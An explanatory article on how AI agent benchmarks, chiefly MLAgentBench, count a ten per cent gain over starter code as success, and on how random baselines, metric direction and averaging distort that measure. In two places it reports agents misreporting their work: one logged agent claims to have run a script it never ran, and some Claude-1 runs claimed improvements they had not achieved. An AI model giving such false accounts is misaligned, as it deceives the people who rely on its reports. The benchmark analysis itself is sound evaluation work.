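# Success as a percentage gain over starter code in AI agent benchmarks: weaknesses and better reference points

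## How agent benchmarks decide that a result is a success

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems and a fixed scoring method that researchers share to compare their systems. Benchmarks for language models long consisted mostly of questions with known answers, but more recently researchers have written benchmarks for agents too. In this field, an agent is a language model that acts through tools. The agents discussed here write and run code over many steps, reading the output and deciding what to do next.

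In some agent benchmarks, the agent starts with a working machine-learning program and has to improve it. The program may classify photographs, predict house prices or train a small language model. The benchmark then measures the result, for example as the percentage of photographs classified correctly or the running time in seconds. In MLAgentBench, an early benchmark of this kind, a run succeeds if its result beats the supplied program's by more than ten per cent. Other benchmark makers compare the result with something else or set no threshold for success.

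### One task from start to finish

Each task in MLAgentBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), consists of a description and a folder of files. The description gives the goal, the metric that decides the score, and the required format for the answer. It may also set limits, such as on the model's size or training time. The folder the agent starts with typically holds training data with the right answers, test data without them, notes on both, and starter code. The starter code usually loads the data, trains a simple model and writes its predictions to a file in the required format, so it already produces a valid but unimpressive entry.

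A language model only produces text, so a separate program, the scaffold, connects it to the folder. The scaffold gives the model a list of actions (read a file, edit a file, run a Python script, declare the final answer), carries out the one the model picks, and returns the output as text. The model then picks another action. *FML-bench* (2025), a later benchmark of research tasks, instructs the agent to read the recorded results of the original code, propose an idea, edit the files, run a fixed list of commands, fix whatever breaks, note the result, and repeat until it reaches the iteration limit. Some of the files are read-only.

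Huang and colleagues describe one such run on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The starter code trained a small neural network that classified 52.53% of the test images correctly after five passes through the training data. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude-1, first tried a higher learning rate (bigger steps during training), and accuracy fell badly. It then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network memorises less, and accuracy was 49.34%, still below the starter code's. Then it gave the network more filters, the small pattern detectors in each layer, and accuracy rose to 64.31%. The agent saved its predictions for the test images and stopped.

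Depending on the benchmark, an agent may submit a file of predictions, a trained model or only code. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the edited source code. The evaluators run it from scratch in a fresh environment for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model.

The score that counts usually comes from a test whose answers the agent cannot see. In the tasks behind *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), for example, the evaluator compares the agent's file of predictions with the true labels and keeps the result from the agent. The agent still needs something to steer by, so it can normally check a cheaper or partial score while it works. But an agent can tune its program towards any score that it can check again and again, and the tuned program may do worse on fresh data. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks,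 scored submissions both on cases that the agents could see and on hidden ones. The models did 18 points worse on the hidden cases on average. (Not every benchmark keeps the two apart. In the CIFAR-10 run, the agent's own notes record accuracy on the test set after each experiment.)

### Why these tasks have no natural pass mark

Success is easier to define for an ordinary programming task. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of such tasks, the agent gets a bug report from a real software project and writes a patch. The patch is judged by unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. The tests that the bug had broken must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. The tests can be wrong. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that, among the top 30 agents on a checked version of SWE-bench,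 stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. But it is still clear what a pass should mean, because the bug is either fixed or not, and a perfect test would show which.

No such fact lies behind an accuracy of 64.31%. The new model gets more photographs right than the old one, and a better model would get more right still. Nothing happens at 60% or at 70% that turns a failed classifier into a working one. (A company with a particular product in mind may have a line of its own, below which the classifier is useless to it, but a benchmark has no product in mind.)

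Some benchmark makers do not set a pass mark. Cole and colleagues made it a design principle that tasks have continuous scores and that the agent cannot tell from any score that it has finished. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own running time, sets no pass mark for seven of the existing benchmarks it draws on, which report only a continuous score.

The two sorts of task are also less distinct than they appear in SWE-bench. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a limit, and reports only a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues found that the tests for 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold in this way. They reran 13 of the 18, changing the tests only to print the quantity. In one of these, a portfolio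 optimisation task, every run by three leading models passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for one model and 1.3-fold for the other two.

The main attraction of a pass mark is that it removes the units in which each task is measured. A collection of tasks may include one scored by accuracy, one by the average error of a price forecast and one by running time in seconds. Higher is better for accuracy, but lower is better for the other two. Chi and colleagues use ten metrics in their suite, including a solve rate, an aesthetic score for generated pictures and perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better), and they conclude that these cannot be averaged as they stand. *MLS-Bench* (2026) addresses the same problem by converting every metric to a common direction and scale before combining them.

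A pass mark crudely converts each run's result to a one or a zero, so the success rate, the share of runs that pass, can be calculated for any mix of tasks. *MLR-Copilot* (2024), which presents a system for automating machine-learning research, tested the system eight times on each of five tasks and adopted the ten per cent rule. With GPT-4 as its model, the system passed on five of the eight runs on one task (62.5%) and on one of the eight on another (12.5%). The average over all five tasks was 40%, a figure readers can understand without knowing the tasks' metrics.

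Converting scores to pass or fail loses a lot of information, and what is lost depends on where the pass mark is set. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests with human results for comparison. If a run passes by matching the median human contestant, the ten best models are statistically tied, although their contest scores separate them into three groups. If a run has to match the contest winner instead, the newest models can be told apart again, but 89% of the models from 2025 and earlier score zero on every task. A single pass mark can distinguish only between agents whose ability is near it, and raising the mark shifts that range of ability without widening it.

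### Relative gain and percentage points

The success threshold is the smallest gain that a benchmark counts as a success. To use one threshold across a whole suite, benchmark makers need a way to express gains in accuracy, error and running time alike. A common choice is the relative gain: the improvement over the baseline, divided by the baseline. The baseline is the score with which they compare the agent's result, often the score of the untouched starter code. With *b* for the baseline and *s* for the agent's score, there are two versions:

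- where higher is better (accuracy): relative gain = (*s* − *b*) / *b*
- where lower is better (error, running time): relative gain = (*b* − *s*) / *b*

The order of subtraction depends on whether higher or lower scores are better, so an improvement always comes out positive. The division removes the units. If an agent cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 45, the relative gain is 25%, whether the time is measured in seconds or minutes.

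Because accuracy is already a percentage, a "ten per cent" improvement over starter code can mean either a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The CIFAR-10 agent went from 52.53% to 64.31%, a gain of 11.78 percentage points, or a relative gain of 22.4% (11.78 / 52.53). The threshold for success would be 57.78% if "ten per cent" means relative gain and 62.53% if it means percentage points. This run passes both thresholds, but a run that ended at 60% would pass only the first.

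The formula puts all metrics into the same form, but the same percentage gain is not equally hard to achieve on each. Suppose an agent raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of 1.1%. If the benchmark reported the error rate instead, the same predictions would lower it from 10% to 9%, a relative gain of 10%. The largest possible gain also varies. An error or a running time can't fall below zero, so its gain can't exceed 100%, whereas an accuracy that starts at 10% can in principle rise by 900%. Some metrics also have no natural zero, which a percentage gain requires. A rank correlation, which measures how well a predicted ordering matches the true one, may start at zero, which makes the relative gain undefined, or below zero, which gives it the wrong sign. Dong and colleagues keep ratios for positive quantities such as running time and use a different formula for metrics with no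 natural zero.

The choice of threshold is separate from the choice of baseline, and benchmark makers vary both. A 10% gain over a weak program may be much easier to achieve than any gain over a strong one. One measure in *ResearchGym* (2026) is the share of runs that beat the strongest baseline supplied with the task by any margin, so the threshold is in effect zero but the baseline is demanding. *NatureBench* (2026) also sets the threshold at zero, using a relative gap that covers several kinds of metric, but it compares each result with the one reported in a published paper.

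### What to compare a score with

Chance level is the score of predictions made without any information about the inputs. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, it is an accuracy of 50%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it is 10%, so the starter code in the run above had already learned a fair amount. Chance level is higher when one answer is more common than the others. If 95 of every 100 patients in a test set are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" scores 95% without reading any records. When the task is to predict a quantity, the equivalent is to predict the same value every time, such as the average of the training data. Running time has no chance level, because a program must do the work before it can be timed. A near-random baseline is one at or close to chance level.

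A reference point is a known score that gives meaning to an agent's score. The lowest is usually chance level, followed by the starter code, which may be anything from a dummy to a respectable program. Next is a simple model, a standard method applied with little effort, which a competent person would try in the first half hour. Human results follow, such as those of the median entrant in a public competition, the medal winners, or an expert the benchmark makers hired to solve the task. Above these are the best published result and the theoretical optimum, such as perfect accuracy, zero error or the shortest time that the hardware permits. This order is approximate, because an expert given a day may fall short of a published record or beat it. The theoretical optimum may also be out of reach if the data are noisy. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of 46 good practices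 for benchmarks, recommends that benchmark makers state the floor and ceiling of their metric, as well as the human and random levels, because these help readers understand what a score means.

A pass establishes only that the agent's score exceeded a chosen reference point by a chosen margin. The agent may have improved a sound program, or it may have fixed something that any working model would have fixed. The difference matters beyond the rankings because AI developers have used such scores to judge how capable their models are of doing AI research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a training task scored by the share of the baseline's running time that the agent saves. Anthropic reports that its recent models have surpassed the best human results on many of its automated research tasks, which now carry little weight in its decisions about risk thresholds.

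## MLAgentBench: a ten per cent gain over starter code counts as success

Four researchers at Stanford University, Qian Huang, Jian Vora, Percy Liang and Jure Leskovec, released MLAgentBench in October 2023. They wanted to know whether language models can do the experimental work of machine-learning research, and they chose this field because its experiments are fairly quick, run entirely on a computer and end in a number. The first version has 15 tasks. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024), in *MLAgentBench*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, cut the suite to 13. (Two of the original tasks had no numerical score, and 13 is the number left without them.)

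### The tasks and their starter code

Huang and colleagues mixed well-known datasets with recent ones that were probably not in the language models' training data. Several tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions and ranks the entrants. The table lists the 15 tasks in the first version, using the researchers' own categories.

| Group | Task | What the agent has to do | Baseline |
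|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical tasks | cifar10 | Classify small photographs | Starter code |
| | imdb | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | Random prediction |
| | ogbn-arxiv | Sort papers in a citation network by subject | Starter code |
| Classic Kaggle | house-price | Predict the sale prices of houses | Random prediction |
| | spaceship-titanic | Predict a yes-or-no outcome for each passenger of a fictional spaceship | Random prediction |
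| Kaggle challenges | parkinsons-disease | Forecast the course of Parkinson's disease | Starter code |
| | fathomnet | Identify sea animals in underwater photographs | Random prediction |
| | feedback | Grade essays by learners of English | Starter code |
| | identify-contrails | Mark aircraft trails in satellite images | Starter code |
| Current research | CLRS | Train a network to imitate classic algorithms | Starter code |
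| | BabyLM | Train a language model on about 10 million words | Starter code |
| Improve code | llama-inference | Make a language model generate text faster | Starter code's speed |
| | vectorization | Make an image network run faster | Starter code's speed |
| LLM tools | literature-review-tool | Write a tool that reviews research papers | None |
| | bibtex-generation | Write a tool that turns a sketch into references | None |

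In seven of the prediction tasks, the starter code trains a simple model, which the agent can change piece by piece. In the two speed tasks, the starter code works but is slow. One program generates text with Llama 7B, a language model from Meta, and the other runs images through a neural network written with nested loops, which a programmer would normally replace with operations on whole arrays. The researchers timed the agent's version of each. They judged the two tool-writing tasks by hand, and no run completed either one, though a few came close.

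### The success rule

Huang and colleagues count a run as a success if its result "at the last step" is more than 10% better than the starter code's average score. Only the final state of the agent's folder counts, so an agent that reaches a good result and then overwrites it with a bad one fails, even though the benchmark saves a copy of the folder after every action. The rule uses an average because training a neural network involves chance, so the same script ends with a somewhat different accuracy each time.

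The project's code repository, *MLAgentBench*, includes a dummy agent that measures the baseline by running the supplied training script unchanged and submitting the result. The same program therefore evaluates the baseline and the agents' entries.

Both the agent and anyone applying the ten per cent rule need to know whether a higher or lower score is better on each metric. While developing the Parkinson's task, Huang and colleagues saw an agent raise its score from 61.40 to 76.16 and record this as an improvement. The metric was SMAPE, a percentage error for which lower is better, so the relative gain was −24%. The researchers attributed the mistake to their own task description, which had not told the agent how to interpret the metric.

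### Four tasks with no working starter code

Four of the 13 scored tasks do not use the baseline stated in the rule. In an appendix to the first version, Huang and colleagues explain that the code supplied for house-price, spaceship-titanic, imdb and fathomnet does not run by itself, so there was no starter score. They compared the agents' results with "trivial random prediction" instead, for example an accuracy of 0.5 on imdb.

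In these tasks the agent has more to write. The instructions for imdb are to fine-tune BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, and the agent must write the code. In the two classic Kaggle tasks it has to prepare the data, write and train a model, and follow the site's submission format. Success therefore shows that the agent produced a program that runs from start to finish, which the starter code already does on cifar10. The predictions hardly have to be good, since an accuracy of 55% on imdb is a ten per cent relative gain over the 50% expected from guessing.

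The four tasks strongly affect an agent's average success rate. An agent that always passed them and failed the other nine would average 30.8% (4 / 13) without improving any working program.

Huang and colleagues give a baseline value only for imdb. For house-price, "random prediction" does not define a single baseline, because the error depends on how one draws the random prices. The repository does not resolve this. Its version of the rule uses the phrase "baseline in starter code", and its instructions are to obtain baselines by running the dummy agent on all tasks. If a task's script crashes, the dummy agent has nothing to submit, so the user would have to get the baseline from somewhere else.

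### What "10%" meant in the CIFAR-10 run

Huang and colleagues printed the full log of the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, in which accuracy rose from 52.53% to 64.31%. The agent was told to improve the model's performance "for more than 10%", with no more than ten passes through the training data. In its final answer, it reported an improvement of "over 11%". It had evidently subtracted one accuracy from the other and got 11.78, so it took the target to be ten percentage points.

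The rule must use relative gain to cover the whole suite, but the instruction doesn't tell the agent this. An agent that read the instruction as a relative gain could therefore stop sooner than one that read it as percentage points. The researchers were not always careful with percentages either. They report that GPT-4 agents used "119.1% less tokens" (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the others. A token count can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure makes sense only if they divided the difference by the smaller number, in which case the real reduction was about 54%.

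The log also shows how much the baseline varies by chance. The agent's second experiment was supposed to add dropout, but the edit only created four dropout layers and never connected them to the network. The agent had in effect trained the starter network a second time, and accuracy came out at 49.34%, 3.19 points lower than the first time. In another logged run, the baseline was 51.80%. Going from the lowest of these three results to the highest would be a relative gain of 6.5%, with no improvement to the program. Three results are too few to measure the spread properly, but they suggest that a threshold of 5% would let some runs pass by luck, while 10% leaves a margin.

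The agent's first experiment, with the higher learning rate, ended at 9.99%, which is chance level for ten classes. The successful edit was a small one that increased the number of filters from six to 32 in the starter network's first layer and from 16 to 64 in its second. The agent then wrote a new script to save the predictions and noted in its plan that it had run the script, but the log contains no such step. A valid file existed because the previous script had already saved predictions from the 64.31% model. The evaluator scores only the file, so the false note did not affect the score.

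### Results in 2023 and 2024

For the first version, Huang and colleagues built a simple agent and ran it on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. They tested it with and without a research log, a file in which the agent keeps summaries of its earlier steps. They also adapted two existing agents, AutoGPT and LangChain, and ran both on Claude-1. Each Claude-1 agent had 25 runs per task, with up to 50 actions per run. Because GPT-4 was expensive, the GPT-4 agents had only eight runs per task, with up to 30 actions per run.

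GPT-4 did best on almost every task, the exception being house-price, where Claude-1 did better. On ogbn-arxiv, GPT-4 succeeded in almost 90% of runs, which must mean seven out of eight, and its average gain was 48.18%. On the recent Kaggle challenges and BabyLM, success rates were between 0 and 30%, and no run succeeded on BabyLM.

With so few runs, these success rates are imprecise. Seven successes in eight runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to nearly 100%. The average gains also leave out every run that ended without a valid submission, so an agent that usually crashed but did very well otherwise would have a high average gain despite a low success rate.

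Huang and colleagues point out that agents did well on older datasets and badly on those that appeared after the models' training. Familiarity may well explain part of this, but the baselines differ too. Three of the five older prediction tasks (imdb, house-price and spaceship-titanic) have a random baseline, compared with only one of the six newer ones (fathomnet). Random baselines can't fully explain the gap, since ogbn-arxiv had the highest success rate and its starter code trains a real model. Still, any comparison of old and new tasks on this benchmark partly reflects the lower thresholds on the old ones.

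The researchers used the logs to sort the CIFAR-10 runs by what went wrong. In about 40% of the Claude-1 runs, the agent got stuck debugging its own changes, and in about 20% it reported results it had not obtained. In one of these, it had a baseline of 51.80% on record, reached 26.35%, and claimed an improvement of ten per cent. GPT-4 mostly avoided both problems and failed more often because of bad plans. The research log did not always help, and agents did better without it on the three canonical tasks. The researchers suggest that a long history distracted the agent on simple problems and led it to make larger changes that it then could not debug.

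Of the seven models in the ICML version, Anthropic's Claude v3 Opus did best, with an average success rate of 37.5%. Huang and colleagues again report a wide spread, from 100% on some older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges. All these models are long out of date, and the figures now matter mainly for what they show about the rule.

### The case for the rule

The rule is a sensible one, especially for 2023. The benchmark makers need no human experts or competition results and only have to run a script they have already written. This matters most for tasks such as BabyLM and CLRS, where researchers had not yet agreed on the best approach and no settled standard existed. For the speed tasks, starter code also has an advantage over a published record because anyone can time it on the same machine as the agent's version, while times from different computers cannot be compared fairly.

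The ten per cent threshold also applies to any metric with a meaningful zero. It gives some protection against lucky runs, as the three CIFAR-10 baselines suggest. If any gain counted, an agent that changed nothing and retrained the network would pass about half the time.

The ten per cent rule suited agents that often failed to finish. Huang and colleagues say they supplied starter code to make sure that agents could submit properly, yet most of the agents running on Claude-1 still had success rates near zero outside a handful of tasks. Nearly all of these agents would have scored zero against a demanding human standard, whereas a test that requires a modest gain can separate those that complete a cycle of editing, running and checking from those that don't. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues later ran the MLAgentBench scaffold on Kaggle competitions, where it produced a valid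 submission in 44.3% of attempts and won a medal in 0.8%.

This defence weakens as agents improve. Once nearly every run ends in a valid submission, a low threshold no longer distinguishes between agents, and the choice of baseline matters much more. The defence also applies less well to the four tasks with random baselines. If the aim was to test whether an agent can build a working program from a template, a valid submission scoring reliably above chance would have been enough, and the researchers could have reported that result separately from improvements to a trained model.

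### A rerun without the pass mark

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, used the same tasks without the pass mark to test two models before their release. NIST (2024) reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November, and US AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1 in December.

The institute left out four of the 13 tasks (identify-contrails, CLRS, BabyLM and vectorization) because their starter code was "limited or unavailable". It kept all four tasks with random baselines. It also wrote much longer instructions, so that agents spent less time working out which metric would decide their score, and in a few cases changed the baseline solution or the evaluation code.

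Each result then went onto a scale from 0% to 100%. The bottom is the score of the starter code or, where there is none, of a simple substitute such as predicting the same value every time. The top is the best human score on a public leaderboard or, failing that, the best value the metric allows. With *b* for the bottom, *t* for the top and *s* for the agent's score:

normalised score = (*s* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

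Suppose that a scale for CIFAR-10 runs from 0% at an accuracy of 52.53% to 100% at perfect accuracy. The run that ended at 64.31% accuracy would then score 24.8%, and an agent that just met the ten per cent rule, with 57.78% accuracy, would score 11.1%.

US AISI counted scores below the baseline as zero, along with runs without a submission, to limit the effect of very bad results. But this means an agent that achieves nothing can still average above zero if its results vary by chance around the baseline, because the bad results don't offset the good ones.

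In November, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% and the older version 46%. In December, they averaged 49% and 30%, and o1 averaged 48%. The omission of house-price from the December results table does not explain why both Sonnets fell, because on the eight tasks that appear in both tables, the upgraded model still went from 58% to 49% and the older one from 44% to 30%. On llama-inference, the older Sonnet dropped from 47% to 3%.

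The conditions changed between the two tests. In November, agents had five attempts per task and up to 60 messages in each, and a single command could run for ten minutes, so an attempt could last ten hours. In December they had ten attempts and up to 100 messages, but only two hours of running time. The shorter time may have hurt them, but chance could also account for much of the difference, since attempts by the same model varied widely. Counting only the best of its ten attempts on each task raises o1's average from 48% to 81%.

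Unlike the pass mark, the new scale distinguishes a small gain from a large one. But its zero point still depends on what the benchmark makers supplied, which is a trained network on CIFAR-10 and perhaps only a constant guess on a task whose starter code does not run.

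## What a ten per cent gain proves when the baseline is random

Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024) object to the ten per cent rule in *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, which compares their data-science agent, Agent K, with human entrants on Kaggle. They write that the baseline "can sometimes represent minimal predictive performance, such as random predictions", and contrast this with a robust comparison against established leaderboards. The objection takes up two sentences of an appendix and includes no figures. Simple arithmetic can supply them, and on some kinds of task the result is worse than the objection suggests, because a program can pass without using its input data.

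### Classification

Suppose that a test set has *k* equally common classes. Guessing gives an accuracy of 1/*k*, so an agent needs more than 1.1/*k* to pass. The size of this step is easier to judge as a share of the whole distance from chance to perfect accuracy:

share of the distance = (1.1/*k* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) = 0.1 / (*k* − 1)

| Classes | Chance level | Pass mark | Share of the distance from chance to perfect |
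|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The last column is also the share of test items that a program would have to get right by skill if it guessed on all the others. With two classes that is one item in ten, and with 100 classes about one in a thousand. So the more classes there are, the less skill a pass requires. (This happens only because the metric is accuracy. If the benchmark makers scored the error rate instead, a ten per cent gain over guessing would cover exactly 10% of the distance for any number of classes, and the pass mark for 100 classes would be an accuracy of 10.9%.)

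The pass mark on imdb, the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones, is 55% accuracy. González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán (2020), in *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification*, trained several classifiers on 25,000 of these reviews and tested them on another 25,000. One was a bag-of-words logistic regression, which gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds the weights up, ignoring word order. It reached 89.49%. BERT, the model that the agent must fine-tune under the MLAgentBench instructions, reached 93.87%.

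Other papers report similar figures. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.91% accuracy for the same kind of bag-of-words model and 85.15% for the worst of the seven models it tested. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports that adjusting the fine-tuning lowered BERT's error to 5.42%, an accuracy of 94.58%. A bag-of-words model therefore beats guessing by about 39 percentage points, while MLAgentBench requires a gain of just over five points for success.

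Much cruder programs can pass. Take a rule that calls a review negative if it contains one particular word, such as "boring", and positive otherwise. If the word appeared in 15% of negative reviews and 3% of positive ones, the rule would be right on 56% of all reviews. A badly broken program could pass too. Suppose an agent fine-tunes BERT to 93.87% accuracy, but a bug then shuffles 88% of the predictions among the reviews. The shuffled predictions would be right half the time, so the file would still pass.

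When the classes are not equally common, "random prediction" can mean at least two things. If 70% of the answers are "yes", tossing a coin gives an accuracy of 50%, while guessing "yes" 70% of the time gives 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Always answering "yes" gives 70%, a relative gain of 40% over the coin and 21% over the proportional guesses, so a program that ignores its input passes the ten per cent threshold against either baseline. Against proportional guesses, always giving the more common answer passes whenever that answer makes up between about 56% and 90% of the test set.

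### Predicting a quantity

Predicting house prices is a similar case. A common metric is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true prices, a measure of their spread around the average. Suppose the baseline program draws each prediction at random from the distribution of true prices. Each error is then the difference between two independent draws. The variances of independent draws add up, so the mean squared error is 2σ² and its root is σ√2, or about 1.41σ.

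A program that predicts the average price for every house has an error of σ. Its relative gain over the random baseline is 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, so it easily passes the 10% threshold without using any features of the houses.

The pass mark is 90% of 1.41σ, or 1.27σ, which is worse than the error of this constant prediction. An agent could pass by taking the random baseline and moving every guess a quarter of the way towards the average. The predictions would still be pure noise, but their error would be 1.25σ, a gain of 11.6%.

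If the baseline is instead the constant prediction, an agent has to get below 0.9σ, so its model must explain at least 19% of the variance in prices (1 − 0.9²). That is still a modest result, but the agent can't reach it without learning something from the data. Both baselines are at chance level in the sense that neither uses the inputs, but the ten per cent rule tests prediction only when the baseline is the constant. The constant that US AISI gave as an example of a substitute baseline therefore avoids the problem.

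The size of the gain also depends on the error formula. If the benchmark uses mean squared error, without the square root, the same constant prediction improves on the same random baseline by 50% instead of 29%.

### Scores that start near zero

In some tasks a random answer is almost never right. Fathomnet, which uses underwater photographs, is probably one of them. Object detection scores usually run from zero to one, and a program that guesses will score very close to zero if it has to find an animal in the picture and pick its species from a long list.

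Suppose the baseline is 0.001. The pass mark is then 0.0011. A poor detector that scores 0.05 has a relative gain of 4,900%. If another set of random guesses scored 0.002, the gain would fall to 2,400%, although the detector was the same. If the guesses scored exactly zero, the relative gain would be undefined, because calculating it would require division by zero. Rewriting the rule as "more than 1.1 times the baseline" would avoid the division, but then any score above zero would pass.

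This problem affects only metrics where higher is better, since an error that starts near zero belongs to an excellent baseline.

### Luck and weakness

A program with no skill may pass by luck, and one with very little skill may pass because the threshold is low. A larger test set makes lucky passes less likely but doesn't raise the threshold.

Sun and colleagues list 25,000 reviews in the standard imdb test set. On a set that size, the accuracy of pure guessing has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, which is the typical distance between the accuracy on one test set and the long-run average of 50%. A score of 55% is almost 16 standard errors above chance, so luck is not a serious explanation for a pass on imdb.

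On a test set of 200 reviews, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and guessing would pass 6.9% of the time. If an agent could check its test score and try again, 25 sets of guesses would give it an 83% chance of passing at least once. The pass rate also depends on whether the baseline is the theoretical 50% or the score of one actual set of random guesses. An actual set may score low by chance, and a new set beats its score by ten per cent about 17% of the time.

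For a test set of a given size, guessing is more likely to pass when there are more classes. With *n* test items and *k* equally common classes, the pass mark lies 0.1 × √(*n* / (*k* − 1)) standard errors above chance. Guessing would pass roughly once in 700 attempts if the pass mark were three standard errors above chance, which requires about 900 test items for two classes, 8,100 for ten and 89,100 for a hundred. With 100 classes, guessing passes about 15% of the time even with 10,000 test items.

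A model can be reliably better than chance and still be poor. On 25,000 reviews, an accuracy of 51% is more than three standard errors above chance, so a program that reaches it has almost certainly learned something real about the reviews, but it is still nearly useless. The ten per cent threshold on imdb is therefore much stricter than it needs to be to rule out luck, and much too lenient to rule out a poor model. With a test set of a million reviews, the poor model's accuracy would be measured more precisely, but the model would still pass.

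(A larger test set does not remove the variation between training runs seen on cifar10. That takes repeated runs or a wider margin.)

### Averages across tasks

Huang and colleagues report the average improvement for each task separately. This is wise, because an average of relative gains across tasks depends mostly on the tasks with the weakest baselines. The table gives an invented example with two agents and three tasks, though the cifar10 baseline is real and comes from the run described earlier.

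| Task | Baseline | Agent A | Gain of A | Agent B | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar10 (accuracy) | 52.53% | 80% | 52% | 55% | 5% |
| imdb (accuracy) | 50% | 94% | 88% | 60% | 20% |
| Detection (score from 0 to 1) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 400% | 0.08 | 700% |
| Average gain | | | 180% | | 242% |

Agent A trained a decent image classifier and a very good text classifier, while Agent B barely improved the image classifier and trained a poor text classifier. Yet B comes out well ahead on average because of a 0.03 difference on the detection task, where both agents did badly.

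Other ways of averaging reverse the order. If we express each result as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, A averages 50% and B 11%. The geometric mean of the ratios of score to baseline (the cube root of their product) is also higher for A, at 2.43 against 2.16, but it is undefined when a baseline is zero.

The ten per cent rule is less prone to this distortion than the average gain, because gains of 11% and 700% each count as one pass. But weak baselines still affect the success rate by making some passes much easier than others.

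### Percentage gains and standing among human competitors

The second part of the objection concerns leaderboards. Kaggle awards medals to entrants near the top of a competition's ranking, so one can check whether large percentage gains go with high places. *Diversity over Scale* (2026), a study of groups of small open-weight models that improve their own programs, reports both for the same runs. All runs on a competition start from the same program, usually a first attempt by one of the models.

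Percentage gains over the starter code are a poor guide to medals. On Detecting Insults, a run with a 2.5% gain reached gold-medal level. On TPS December 2021, a tabular-data competition, a gain of 40.3% earned no medal, though another run's gain of 57.4% earned gold. In Random Acts of Pizza, where the goal is to predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed, the starter code was close to random, scoring 0.5694 on a metric where guessing gives 0.5. Two runs improved on it by 36.8% and 32.7%, but both reached only bronze.

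These percentages come from competitions with different metrics, so the exact figures don't mean much. Within a single competition, larger gains must go with better medals because all runs have the same starting point. Comparing gains across competitions, or applying one threshold to all of them, is a problem when the starter programs differ in quality.

The study also has a case similar to the four tasks in MLAgentBench. For a competition on New York taxi fares, no model in the group wrote a working program within 30 calls. The baseline is the competition's sample file, which organisers supply to show the required format and usually fill with placeholder values. Benchmark makers can easily end up with a dummy baseline when they need one for every task and have no working program for one of them.

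### What a pass does establish

A pass over a random baseline shows that the agent got a training pipeline to work. To pass on imdb, an agent has to load the reviews, convert them into BERT's input format, train the model, match each prediction to the right review and write a valid file. If the predictions end up in random order, accuracy is about 50% and the run fails. A poorly chosen learning rate can also make training fail. Sun and colleagues normally fine-tuned BERT with a learning rate of 0.00002, and when they raised it twentyfold to 0.0004, training failed to converge.

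The low pass mark may also make less difference on imdb than the arithmetic suggests. It matters only if many runs finish between 55% and, say, 85%, and few of the sourced results fall in that range. Even when Sun and colleagues built their classifier on the output of BERT's lowest layer, which should be the least informative, it classified 88.93% of the reviews correctly. Most agents that get the model to train at all will probably finish well above 80%, and most others will finish at chance or without a submission. If so, a pass mark of 80% would give nearly the same success rate as one of 55%. Confirming this would require the individual scores, which a success rate doesn't show.

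Agents in 2023 were unreliable, so a pass was useful information even when it showed only that the program ran and had learned something. Such a pass does not show that the agent is good at classifying text, and it is a mistake to count it as equivalent to a ten per cent gain over a trained network.

This defence does not apply to house-price if the random predictions followed the distribution of real prices. A neural network that fails to learn from its inputs often predicts roughly the average for everything. On a balanced classification task, the equivalent failure gives chance accuracy and the run fails, but on house-price it gives a gain of about 29% and the run passes. A pass then shows only that the agent produced a file of sensible numbers in the right format. To show that the model works, the benchmark makers would at least have to compare its result with the best constant prediction.

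### Which MLAgentBench tasks the objection reaches

Grosnit and colleagues describe MLAgentBench as a benchmark of six Kaggle tasks, but it also scores seven tasks from elsewhere. Their complaint about random predictions applies to imdb and three of the Kaggle tasks (house-price, spaceship-titanic and fathomnet), so their word "sometimes" is accurate.

This problem does not apply to cifar10, where the pass mark lies 53% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 10% for imdb. It also does not apply to the two speed tasks, which have no chance level, although slow starter code can cause a similar problem.

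The starter code for the other six tasks trains a model, but a trained model can still be weak. The GPT-4 agent's average gain of 48.18% on ogbn-arxiv means that the baseline accuracy was at most 67.5% (100 / 1.4818), and lower if the agent's models were less than perfect. The weaker the starter model is compared with what a competent person would build, the less a ten per cent gain over it proves.

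The complaint about leaderboards applies more widely among the Kaggle tasks. Parkinsons-disease, feedback and identify-contrails all have trained baselines, but an agent that beats a simple model by ten per cent could still be near the bottom of the human ranking. The complaint is weaker for CLRS and BabyLM, which had no settled standard.

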